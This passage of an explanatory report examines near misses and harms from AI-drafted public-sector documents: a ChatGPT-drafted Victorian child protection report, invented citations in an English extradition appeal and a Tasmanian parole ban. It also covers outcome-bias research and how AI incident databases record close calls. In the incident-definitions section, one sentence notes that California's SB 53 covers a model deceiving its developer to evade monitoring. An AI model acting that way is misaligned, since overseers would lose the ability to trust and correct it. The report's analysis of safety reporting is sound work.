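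If the lawyer had missed the error, the risk of a wrong decision would have been 0.5 × 0.1, or one in 20, using the same assumed figures. The lawyer's catch therefore removed a real danger, but the court would probably have avoided a wrong decision without it.

An analyst could also estimate the risk from the months when the team used ChatGPT. If the team filed 50 AI-drafted reports in that time, and one in 25 had a serious error that the manager missed, two such errors would reach the lawyer. The expected number of wrong decisions would be 2 × 0.041, or about 0.08. To find how much risk ChatGPT added, the analyst would subtract the expected number for reports that staff wrote unaided. That number might not be small, since the department's reviewers were also worried about the unit's ordinary risk assessments.

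Multiplying guesses can make the result look more exact than it is. With more optimistic guesses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05, the risk falls below one in 100. With more pessimistic guesses of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.3, it is about 23 in 100. An investigator should publish the range with the reasons for each figure, and say which figure would change the result most if it were wrong. The last figure is probably the hardest to estimate, because a court weighs a report together with everything else it hears.

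### When reviewers share a blind spot

The calculation assumes that the court misses half of the errors the lawyer missed. Multiplying miss rates measured separately for each reviewer is correct only if one reviewer's miss doesn't make the other's more likely. Polished AI text can violate that condition by misleading both the lawyer and the judge, just as it can mislead both the worker and the manager.

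Suppose that half of all serious errors are easy to spot and half are hard. The lawyer misses 70 per cent of the easy ones and 94 per cent of the hard ones. The court and the other parties miss 20 per cent of the easy ones and 80 per cent of the hard ones. The averages are still 0.82 and 0.5, but the hard errors now tend to get past everyone, so the risk rises from 4.1 to about 4.5 in 100.

The manager's review then changes the mix of easy and hard errors. If managers stop 80 per cent of the easy errors but only 20 per cent of the hard ones, four fifths of the errors that reach the lawyer are hard. The risk for those reports is about 6.3 in 100, which is 50 per cent higher than simple multiplication gives. A department that tested its lawyers on ordinary mistakes would therefore overestimate how well they catch the mistakes that managers let through.

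Shared blind spots matter even more when the reviewers are good. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten, one error in 100 gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but one in ten does when they miss the same errors. A second careful reader may therefore add very little unless that person looks for something different, for example by comparing the report with the case file while the first reader checks its reasoning.

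### Nine files out of 100

OVIC found nothing as serious as the report with the doll in its nine examples from the 100 flagged cases, but nine examples are too few to show that such serious errors were rare.

If nine flagged files picked at random are all free of an equally grave error, the rate of such errors among the flagged files could still be anywhere from zero to about 28 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A rate of 28 per cent would mean more than 25 of the 100 files had such an error, yet the probability of picking nine files without one would still be 0.72 to the power of nine, or about 5 per cent.

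This is the best case for the sample, because the calculation assumes the nine files were a random sample. The department supplied them, and OVIC does not explain how the department chose them. If staff picked clear examples of odd language, the files might have been better or worse than the rest, and no confidence level would apply.

The reviewers' reading of all the flagged cases is stronger evidence than OVIC's sample of nine files. The sample was still a worthwhile check on the reviewers' judgement, because they worked for the department under investigation. To rule out five or more equally grave errors among the 100 files, OVIC would have had to read 45 of them, chosen at random, and find no such errors. That is far fewer than the 796 cases the department itself reviewed.

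### How a harmless outcome softens judgement

Knowing that nobody was hurt can also distort how an investigator judges the people involved. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its outcome rather than by what was known when it was made. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in 20 University of Pennsylvania students, who read 15 short medical cases and rated each decision from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). Baron and Hershey gave the students the relevant probabilities and told them to judge the thinking behind each decision.

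In one case, a physician decided to perform a heart operation that had an 8 per cent chance of killing the patient but would otherwise relieve his pain and lengthen his life. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher. The students rated the decision that turned out well higher in 44 per cent of pairs, the other higher in 9 per cent, and the two equally in the rest. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may have understated the bias.

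The sample was tiny, but the result has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart operation scenario to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Even the few dozen participants who said outcomes should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 and 0.96. The replication used a single scenario, so it can't show how large the effect is in others.

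Baron and Hershey note that an investigator who does not know what a decision-maker knew may reasonably treat a bad result as evidence about the decision. A good result can also be evidence, but only if the decision-maker's care helped produce it. In Victoria, the interim orders and the lawyer kept the flawed report from doing damage, so the child's safety is not evidence that the worker or the manager had been careful.

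Experience does not remove the bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been injured. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

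A Dutch experiment comes closer to a near miss, because it included errors that did no damage. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees to give each of six fictional cases a mark out of ten. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The trainee made the same error in both versions of the case, but some supervisors read that the patient recovered, and others that the patient got worse because of an undiagnosed clot.

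The average mark was 6.26 when the patients recovered and 5.25 when they came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same error earned a pass only when the patient recovered. Supervisors also made fewer critical comments after a good outcome, an average of 1.80 compared with 2.35, which left the trainee with less to learn from. The scores did not change significantly when supervisors marked the trainees again after writing their comments, so asking an investigator to reflect harder may do little good.

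People consider an investigation less important when the incident caused little or no harm. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people (members of the public, health staff and safety experts) descriptions of three hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation, and varied only what had happened to the patient. On a five-point scale, participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 after little or no harm, 4.48 after severe harm and 4.73 after a death. Their ratings of staff responsibility rose less, from 2.99 to 3.25. They chose punitive recommendations 42 times after little or no harm and 67 times after a death.

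The experts also showed these effects, but less strongly. Lea and colleagues recruited all participants through social media, so they may have cared more about patient safety than most people do. That may partly explain why even the harmless incidents scored above 4 for importance. People who hear about a near miss may agree that someone should investigate it and still give it less priority than an identical error that hurt someone.

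### Near misses that look like successes

Managers can also take a near miss as a sign that things are going well. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure or a near miss, in which good luck averted failure. Participants gave the manager credit for the near miss, with ratings similar to those after a success and significantly different from those after a failure.

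In further experiments, participants decided how much risk to take. In one, students ran a simulated operation day by day and received estimates of the damage to a vehicle's wheels. Everyone saw data on past failures, but only some read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Across the experiments, people who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A manager who knew the official risk figure could therefore still act as if it were lower.

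A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin. It found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

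Messages to staff may also help. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (2014), Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers found that students and NASA managers examined near misses more critically after reading messages that stressed accountability and the importance of the project. Such messages are easy to send, but people may stop noticing them. A public body could also ask one reviewer to judge the drafting and the checks before learning what happened to the family, so that the outcome can't bias the reviewer's judgement.

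### Wording an investigator can defend

"No harm resulted" is too broad for the Victorian evidence. "No evidence of harm" is not much better unless the investigator says where they looked, because an investigator who looked nowhere could write the same thing. A defensible statement names the people affected, the decisions examined and the comparison made. Using only what OVIC published, it might read:

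> We found no Child Protection or court decision that the flawed report changed. Interim orders had already removed the child from the parents' care. The worker disclosed the family's information to OpenAI without authority, and the parents and the carer told us they were distressed when they learned of this. The error could have contributed to a dangerous long-term order if nobody had caught it. We have not estimated how likely that was, or how often the same way of working would lead to a wrong decision.

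The first sentence would need a list of the decisions examined, which OVIC did not publish. If the investigators had not seen the court's file, they would have to say they relied on the department's account. If they had estimated the risk, they could replace the last sentence with the estimated range and its assumptions.

The department's reviewers considered none of the cases in the other files as serious. OVIC's nine examples can't rule out others like the report with the doll, so presenting the reviewers' view as fact would be an overstatement.

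## Whether a caught error shows that the safeguards work

After a near miss, an organisation can point to the person who caught the error. In Victoria this was the department's lawyer, who questioned the flawed report about a week after it reached the court. People who find this reassuring argue that organisations have several safeguards because each one sometimes fails, and that the system has worked if one of them catches the error in time.

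Others point to the failures that same week. The worker edited the draft but left in the contradiction about the doll, the manager signed it, and the report went to the court. On this view, the department's safeguards had already failed, and the lawyer caught the error by luck, so a similar error in another child's case might go unnoticed.

Collecting more cases would not settle the argument, because organisations seldom hear about errors that nobody catches. Suppose lawyers in two departments each catch ten serious errors in a year, but staff made 11 such errors in one department and 100 in the other. The first group of lawyers caught 91 per cent and the second only 10 per cent, yet both departments' records would list ten errors and ten catches. A department could measure the real rate by adding known errors to practice reports and counting how many its reviewers find. If it has never done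 so, an investigator can still learn something from how someone caught the error.

### A test for a designed catch

A catch is designed if the organisation arranged for it to happen. An investigator can ask three things about whoever noticed the error:

1. Was it this person's job to look for this kind of error?
2. Did they have the information they needed to recognise it?
3. Did they have enough time to find it before anyone relied on the document?

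If every answer is yes, someone else in the same job would probably have caught the error too, and the catch is some evidence that the safeguard works. If any answer is no, the catch depended on something the organisation had not arranged, such as an unusually alert reader. The test covers one safeguard at a time, so a well-planned final check does not show that the earlier safeguards were good.

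The Victorian lawyer's reading of the court report was a weak safeguard. Lawyers ordinarily read such reports before a hearing, but OVIC mentions no instruction to look for AI-drafted text or to judge the quality of a risk assessment, which takes a child protection practitioner's expertise. The lawyer had the whole report, including both statements about the doll, but apparently had not been told that ChatGPT had drafted it. The lawyer read it on the day of a hearing, which left hours at most to act.

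The lawyer's suspicion also began partly with the odd language, and OVIC does not say whether the lawyer noticed the contradiction about the doll. If the worker had asked for plain Australian English, the text might have contained the same misjudgement without the odd wording. Current chatbots can easily write that way, so a department that relies on lawyers noticing strange prose has a safeguard that is getting weaker.

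After an error is caught by luck, the organisation can make catching such errors part of somebody's job. According to OVIC, the department began monitoring its logs for visits to AI tools and automatically reminding the staff who visited them of its guidelines. The reminders may reduce careless use, but they would not help a lawyer recognise a bad assessment, and OVIC describes no new legal review before filing.

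### Two invented judgments in an extradition appeal

In *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, the High Court judge Sweeting (2026) described an error that lasted eight months. Romania wanted two people returned to serve short prison sentences, one for selling fireworks without a licence. Extradition in such cases requires a sentence of at least four months. The two appealed, arguing that the court should consider the sentence for each offence, not the total.

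The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which acted for the Romanian courts, relied on a House of Lords decision that the total is what counts. In a document dated 3 June 2025, it cited later judgments to show that courts still followed that decision. Two of these, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, do not exist. A barrister for the CPS cited them again in a second document nine days later. In September 2025 another judge considered the papers and gave permission for the appeals to go ahead, and still nobody noticed the problem.

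In early February 2026, a week before the hearing, the appellants' lawyers told the CPS that they could not find the two cases in the usual legal databases. The CPS apologised. In a letter of 3 March it accepted that the citations had probably come from an AI tool, but said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document. It also told the court that its own barristers had not noticed the error until the other side raised it.

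That last statement was wrong. The CPS's junior barrister had independently looked for the cases, failed to find them, and told the CPS shortly before the appellants' lawyers did. The CPS corrected its account only on 9 June, after Sweeting had circulated a draft judgment that repeated the mistake. In the meantime, it had planned to raise the matter with the barristers on the assumption that they had overlooked the error, so the junior barrister might have been criticised for missing an error she had reported.

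The correction changes what the case shows about the safeguards, because it means one of the CPS's own checks worked, though late. In the first account, all of those checks had failed and only an opponent stopped the error. Looking up authorities before a hearing is part of a barrister's job, the citations were on the page, and legal databases were available, so this was largely a designed catch. The judgment does not show whether the same barrister had prepared the second document in June. If so, she missed the false citations the first time and found them the second, and an investigator would want to know what she did differently.

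But the CPS also needed to tell the court about the error. The argument its barristers filed on 2 February left out the two cases without explaining why. The court already had two documents that relied on those cases, and a judge who reread them could still have been misled. The appellants' lawyers wrote the next day, so nobody can know whether the CPS would have told the court unprompted. Removing an error quietly protects readers of the next document but not people who have read the earlier ones, and it leaves the organisation with nothing to learn from.

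This was a near miss by any definition. Sweeting found that the errors had no impact on the argument or his judgment because they were discovered before the hearing. He relied on genuine authorities to dismiss both appeals, so the invented ones might have made no difference even if nobody had caught them. He still described the episode in a postscript because a similar error could have had serious consequences in other circumstances.

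### The parole condition in Tasmania

In Tasmania, the opposing side also found invented cases, but much too late. A jury convicted Susan Neill-Fraser in 2010 of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell. She has always maintained her innocence. She left prison on parole in 2022, and in December 2024 the Parole Board of Tasmania banned her from claiming in the media that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. In May 2025 it widened the ban to cover social media, podcasts and statements made through other people.

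The board said it wanted to protect Chappell's family and friends from further distress, according to AAP's *Battle for documents in killer's parole challenge*. It also had a document that argued for the ban and cited earlier legal decisions. Neill-Fraser's legal challenge revealed that these decisions were fictitious and probably generated by AI, according to The Point's *Fake AI-generated case law used to justify media ban on Sue Neill-Fraser*.

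SmarterArticles' blog post *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026) gives the fullest account of the discovery and credits her lawyers. They looked for the cases, could not find them, and raised this with the Supreme Court of Tasmania in August 2026. The other reports fit this account. AAP reports that her lawyers asked the court for the documents the board had used, which suggests that they could not simply check the board's reasoning when it imposed the ban.

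The board withdrew the condition on 25 August 2026. Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on convicted murderer Susan Neill-Fraser* reported this as the board's own decision after the legal challenge. Three weeks later, Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the restrictions invalid.

By then they had restricted her speech for about 20 months, so this was a harm and not a near miss. SmarterArticles, citing the *Guardian*, adds that if she had broken the ban, she might have had to serve the remaining seven years of her term in prison. That did not happen, so the episode contains both a harm and something close to a near miss.

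It is less certain how much of the harm the AI error caused. The Queenslander's *Murderer's 'gag order' lifted after AI error discovered* (2026) describes the order as based on fake AI information, and the state accepted that the board had relied on the document. But according to The Point, Estcourt declared the condition invalid because it denied her a fair procedure, was legally unreasonable and created uncertainty. The condition could have had all of these faults even if every citation had been real. The board also had another reason for the condition, the family's distress, and might have imposed some ban without the document. An inquiry would have to ask the board's members how much weight they gave the invented cases.

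The parolee's lawyers were looking for weaknesses in the board's case, but they were working for her. The board seems to have had nobody who looked up the citations before it acted on them. A court challenge is a designed safeguard of a kind, but it works only for people who bring one, and a parolee without lawyers would probably never have seen the document.

The table applies the test to the people who noticed the errors in the three cases.

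| Who noticed | Their job to look? | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victorian department's lawyer | To read the report, probably; to judge its risk assessment, probably not | The report, but apparently no notice that ChatGPT had drafted it | Hours before a hearing, a week after filing |
| CPS's junior barrister | Yes | The citations and legal databases | About a week before the hearing, eight months after the first filing |
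| Lawyers for the two appellants | Yes, but for their clients | The same | The same |
| Neill-Fraser's lawyers | Yes, but for their client | The board's document, after they had gone to court | None: the ban was already in force |

Only the CPS's barrister came close to being a safeguard designed by the organisation responsible for the error, and even she acted months after the first document was filed. In two of the three cases, opponents found the error because they had a motive to look for it. Child protection reports often lack such a reader, because parents' lawyers won't challenge praise for their clients and a young child can't check a report.

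### Searching for other errors

How an error was caught should also influence where the organisation looks for more. If a routine check found it, the same check has probably been finding others, and reviewing its recent results may be enough. If the error was found only by chance after the checks missed it, everybody whose work passes through those checks may have made similar errors that are still in the files.

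The CPS searched mainly for one person's errors. Senior managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer, found no similar problems and judged the lawyer's work otherwise good. If those cases were typical of the lawyer's work, and the reviewers looked up every citation, the rate of such errors is probably below 4 per cent. This is reassuring about the lawyer, but it doesn't show whether colleagues, who may use the same tools and send documents through the same review process, make similar errors.

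The CPS did look beyond the individual lawyer, reviewing its internal processes, reminding lawyers in its Extradition Unit of their duty to check, and sharing the lessons more widely. It told the court that the incident was isolated and unlikely to recur, but a search confined to one lawyer can't show that an incident is isolated. The barrister's June document is the best reason to look further, because it shows that citations passed from one lawyer's work into another's without anybody looking them up, which could happen between any two lawyers.

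The Victorian department searched more widely, reviewing the whole unit's cases and not just the worker's. This was sensible, since the manager's sign-off had failed and that manager presumably signed other people's reports too. The department did not review other units' files, although, based on its logs, ChatGPT use appeared to be common across the department.

In Tasmania, attention first focused on conduct. The attorney-general, Guy Barnett, said he would ask the chair of the Parole Board to explain its professional standards. *'Please explain' after AI fabricated case law used in Neill-Fraser gag order* (Augustine, 2026) reported that the Greens wanted to know how widely the board had used AI. The Greens' question is more useful, because a board that relied on one unchecked document may have relied on others.

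The government has since commissioned the consultancy KordaMentha to conduct an independent review. According to Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*, the reviewer will examine any instances in which someone gave the board inaccurate or unreliable AI material. The terms of reference also cover how the board analyses the information it receives, what its members and support staff are responsible for, and any weakness that threatens the soundness of its decisions. The reviewer must not decide whether any individual breached a professional or legal duty.

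This search has the widest stated scope of the three, but what it finds depends largely on how the reviewer looks for "any instances". Checking every citation in the board's past documents would be tedious but simple, because each cited case either exists or doesn't. Finding a misjudged account of a prisoner's risk would take someone who knew the file, and if prompts and drafts were missing, it could be impossible to establish where the error came from. The Supreme Court of Tasmania's new guidelines on generative AI, in force since 21 October 2026, apply to documents for the court's own proceedings, so they would not cover a paper that staff write for the parole board.

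### Why a wrong score is easier to catch than a smooth false sentence

All these safeguards assume that a person who reads AI output carefully will notice its errors. The best-known evidence for this comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there decide which reports to investigate, and a statistical model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong inputs, so some of the scores shown to the screeners were wrong.

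*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the screeners saw with the scores the model should have produced. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had not been told to look for faulty scores, so this is good evidence that experienced staff do not simply follow whatever score they are given. However, they may still have followed many of the wrong scores.

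Unlike the Victorian manager, the screeners could compare the score with their own view of the danger, based on what the caller told them and the family history they could look up. Because the score was a single number, a mismatch was easy to see. If a call sounded alarming and the score was 3, the screener knew exactly what to question.

A reader who learns about the family from a drafted report has no such comparison to make. The report might contain 200 sentences, any of which could be wrong. Checking them against the file at a minute each would take more than three hours, which might well be more time than the chatbot saved. Reviewers therefore check only a sample, and they are likely to choose passages that look doubtful, which are rare in fluent text.

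Some AI errors are obvious to any reader. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about AI transcription tools for a study published in 2026. In one example, a child had talked about parents fighting, and the transcript referred to fish fingers, flies or trees. In another, a tool indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had said nothing of the kind. This second error reads like an ordinary case note, and it could change how a council treats a family. Only someone who remembered the conversation could correct it. JUSTICE found that nobody keeps the original audio, so that person's memory may be the only safeguard.

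Invented citations look as convincing as real ones, which is how two of them stayed in the CPS's documents for eight months. But a reader who checks a citation can find out for certain within minutes whether it is real, without knowing anything about the client. The sentence about age-appropriate toys was harder to check, because no database could have shown it to be wrong.

Experiments suggest that people trust well-written answers more than they should. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants tended to overestimate the likelihood, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A report that turns five dot points into five full paragraphs may have the same effect on a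 manager.

Professional skill only partly protects against AI errors. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem in which details in interview notes contradicted what the figures suggested. Consultants who used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. A current model might solve that problem easily, but the study is still relevant because skilled people accepted a plausible analysis when the evidence against it was in their own papers, much as the Victorian worker and manager did.

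None of these studies tested child protection managers reading court reports, so the size of the effect there is unknown. They do suggest why telling reviewers to be more careful may achieve little. The Allegheny screeners could disagree with the score because they had their own judgement to compare it with. A manager could gain some of the same advantage by reading the main facts in the file and writing down a view of the risk before opening the draft. If the manager had written "high risk, sexual use of the child's doll" and the draft described the toys favourably, the conflict would be hard to miss. This would take perhaps half an hour more per report, which a department that adopted AI to save time may be reluctant to allow.

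## What incident databases record about near misses

A department could justify that half-hour more easily if it knew that managers elsewhere had signed similar drafts. Public collections of AI failures are the obvious place to look. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. All three rely mostly on what journalists, courts and regulators have already published.

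### How the databases find their cases

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a published source about an AI failure. Editors write a short record of each new event and attach the source, then add any later sources about that event to the same record. In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

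The AI Incident Database compares its work with aviation, where continual self-examination has helped cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970. But air accident investigators can examine wreckage and interview the crew, while the database's editors mostly read what others have published. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors that the database records allegations and does not independently rule on every claim.

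The OECD has automated most of this work, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two of OpenAI's language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They then classify the individual articles, and the event takes their most common label. Another model writes the summary and other details from three of the articles. The OECD gives the daily number of incidents and hazards as around ten in one place and 30 in another, and acknowledges that the monitor probably holds only a subset of cases.

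The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, which is too short for many public-sector errors. In the English extradition case with two invented judgments, the Crown Prosecution Service took three months to correct its account of who had noticed them. The monitor would probably record news of such a correction as a separate event, if it detected the news at all.

Automatic labels can also blur the difference between actual and possible harm. The OECD's monitor classed *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using AI to Draft Court Ruling with Fabricated* (2025) as an incident, but the explanation for the label mentions errors that "could undermine the legal process", which suggests a hazard. The label may still be right if the ruling had already infringed someone's rights, but a reader would need the court's papers to tell.

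### Which near misses count

Atherton and McGregor's guide defines "near harm" more narrowly than most people would define a near miss. The AI system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system must have prevented that harm. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

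For written work, the guide normally excludes errors in a private draft that someone corrects before use. An invented citation, for example, becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court. If the Victorian manager had noticed the contradiction about the doll before signing, the database would normally have no record of it. Other departments can therefore use the database to learn which errors got past a department's checks, but they will find few examples of checks that worked.

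*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the other definitions also differ. AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm, but only if they become public, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, covers a few dangers that have not yet caused harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring.

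| Scheme | Term | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | AI incident | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Yes, if it became public |
| OECD | AI incident | No, it is an "AI hazard" |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | No |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Only in a few cases that raise catastrophic risk |
| International aviation rules | Serious incident | Yes, the term means that an accident nearly happened |

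"Serious incident" has nearly opposite meanings in aviation and in EU law. SKYbrary's *Reportable Incidents* (2026), an aviation safety reference page, quotes the international rule that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". A public body that asks an AI supplier to report serious incidents should therefore state whether that includes close calls.

### Whether EU law would cover a case like the Victorian one

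Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for many public-service uses. This would in practice delay the reports too, because the duty covers only high-risk systems.

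The Act's definition of harm includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A case like the Victorian one might therefore count as harm if it happened in the EU, even if no decision about the child had changed. Entering a family's details into a public chatbot could breach data protection law. That law also requires personal information to be accurate, so the passage about the doll might be a breach too.

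It is less clear whether anyone would have a duty to report it. Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general writing tool. The duty also falls on the provider, and OpenAI knew nothing about the court report. The duty would be much more likely to apply to a tool sold for deciding who receives public assistance.

### The Victorian case as Incident 807

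The AI Incident Database lists the Victorian case as Incident 807, under the title *ChatGPT Reportedly Introduces Errors in Critical Child Protection Court Report*. Attached to the record are six reports from news outlets and three from OVIC, including a copy of OVIC's executive summary. The editors added a description, a timeline, and the names of the organisations involved.

The record gives the incident date as 25 September 2024, which the editor's timeline lists as the day OVIC published its findings. The worker had drafted the report about a year earlier. The timeline puts the drafting in "early 2024", but OVIC's summary, attached to the same record, shows that the department reported the matter in December 2023. Anyone using these dates to study how quickly public bodies disclose AI errors would wrongly conclude that this one was disclosed immediately.

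The record also lists the child and the family as harmed. In the guide, this field covers people who were "harmed or nearly harmed", but the public page says only "harmed". Readers can't tell from the page that OVIC found no decision about the child that had changed, or that the parents' distress came from the disclosure of their information.

Software classified the case under privacy, with a human cause and an intentional act. This fairly describes a worker typing names into ChatGPT, but it leaves out the misjudgement about the doll. Someone who searched only the categories for misinformation or human-computer interaction would miss the case. The database also suggests similar incidents by comparing text. Its three suggestions for Incident 807 are false debt notices from an Australian government system, Australian shops that collected customers' face prints, and Airbnb's scoring of users'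 trustworthiness, none of which involves a professional signing a chatbot's draft.

For an investigator, the most serious omission is how the error was caught. OVIC's executive summary mentions neither the manager who approved the report nor the lawyer who questioned it. Cyber Daily's *Victorian child protection worker uses ChatGPT for protection report* (2024), one of the attached news stories, also omits them and credits OVIC with finding the 100 suspect cases, which the department's own reviewers had found.

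| What an investigator would ask | Editors' account and OVIC's summary in Incident 807 | OVIC's full report |
|---|---|---|
| What was wrong with the report? | It played down the danger to the child | The same, with more examples |
| Which checks missed the error? | No answer | The worker's editing and the manager's sign-off |
| Who caught it, and when? | No answer | A department lawyer, about a week after filing |
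| Why did the manager approve it? | No answer | No answer |
| What did the worker type? | Personal information, but no prompts | The same, with OVIC's reasons for believing so |
| How many documents did staff draft with ChatGPT? | Signs of it in 100 cases, or "over 100" in the editor's note | Signs of it in 100 cases, with no reliable total |

The record is still useful as an index, because a manager in another country could find the case within minutes and follow the link to OVIC's full report. But most near misses have no regulator's report, so an entry would have to rely on a news story or a short statement from the organisation.

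### Why counts are not error rates

A database gives the number of records but not the four quantities that number depends on. If staff draft N documents with AI, a share e of them contain a serious error, staff privately catch a share c of those errors, and a share p of the rest become public, the expected number of records is N × e × (1 − c) × p.

Suppose staff draft 10,000 documents with AI in one year, and one in 100 has a serious error. They catch 90 of the 100 errors before use, and the press reports two of the other ten. The next year they draft 40,000 documents with a better tool, and one in 200 has a serious error. If the rates of catching and reporting errors stay the same, the number of incident records doubles from two to four, even though the tool is half as likely to make a serious error. These figures are invented, but use of AI has grown quickly enough for the real counts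 to mislead in the same way.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates unless they know how much people used the systems. They also expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language news. It is likely to under-represent ordinary administration inside public offices. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that many of the most consequential AI failures look plausible, and that organisations accept them as normal before anyone recognises a hazard. If they are right, news reports will miss those failures in particular.

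Even the share of near misses within a database is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* describes an early classification of the database in which reviewers judged whether each incident had caused harm or only nearly done so. They marked 41 of 100 incidents as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear, so the true share of near misses in that group could be anywhere from 15 to 59 per cent. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the database's several classifications to all its records.

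Databases can capture a larger share of incidents when many people can report the same kind of event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a study estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others also received some. These collisions are easier to recognise than misjudged sentences, so no reporting system for AI incidents is likely to come close to that figure soon.

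### Systems built to collect near misses

In November 2025, Wei and Heim published a comparison of incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and health care. Eight of the nine had more than one independent database. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the gold standard for voluntary reporting. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, so pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can report a close call to people who have no power to punish them. NASA keeps their identities confidential, and the FAA waives penalties for some unintentional violations if the person reports promptly. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the reports and alert people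 who can fix urgent hazards. They also publish a newsletter and a searchable collection of reports with identifying details removed.

The NHS in England uses a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events, which has replaced the National Reporting and Learning System. Staff can record events that harmed nobody. Hospital staff usually do so through their employer's own software, which forwards the record to the national service. This lets local managers act quickly, but it also lets them learn what their staff have reported. NHS England's safety team looks for risks that may affect other hospitals and can issue national alerts.

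| | US aviation (ASRS) | NHS in England | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports? | NASA, which does not regulate airlines | Usually the employer, then NHS England | The database's editors |
| What protection do reporters get? | Confidentiality and a waiver of some penalties | Records that are not meant to name staff, but no general immunity | Little, because most sources are already public |
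| Who analyses them? | Aviation specialists | Local staff and a national safety team | Editors and outside researchers |
| What comes back? | Warnings, a newsletter and searchable reports | Local changes and national alerts | A public record |

Neither ASRS nor the NHS service can produce a reliable error rate, because people choose what to report, but both have the advantage of first-hand accounts. A pilot can explain which instrument looked wrong and what made them check it, details a journalist may never learn. Staff also hear back, so they can see that reporting achieved something.

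A public body would need to decide whether its reporting system is for learning or for holding people to account. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare, because a worker who expects a fine will not voluntarily report a mistake. Reporting to a regulator such as OVIC makes sense for a serious privacy breach, but it does not encourage staff to report a bad paragraph that a manager corrected. Regulators may also hesitate to ask for reports that could make them look ineffective. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two aims.

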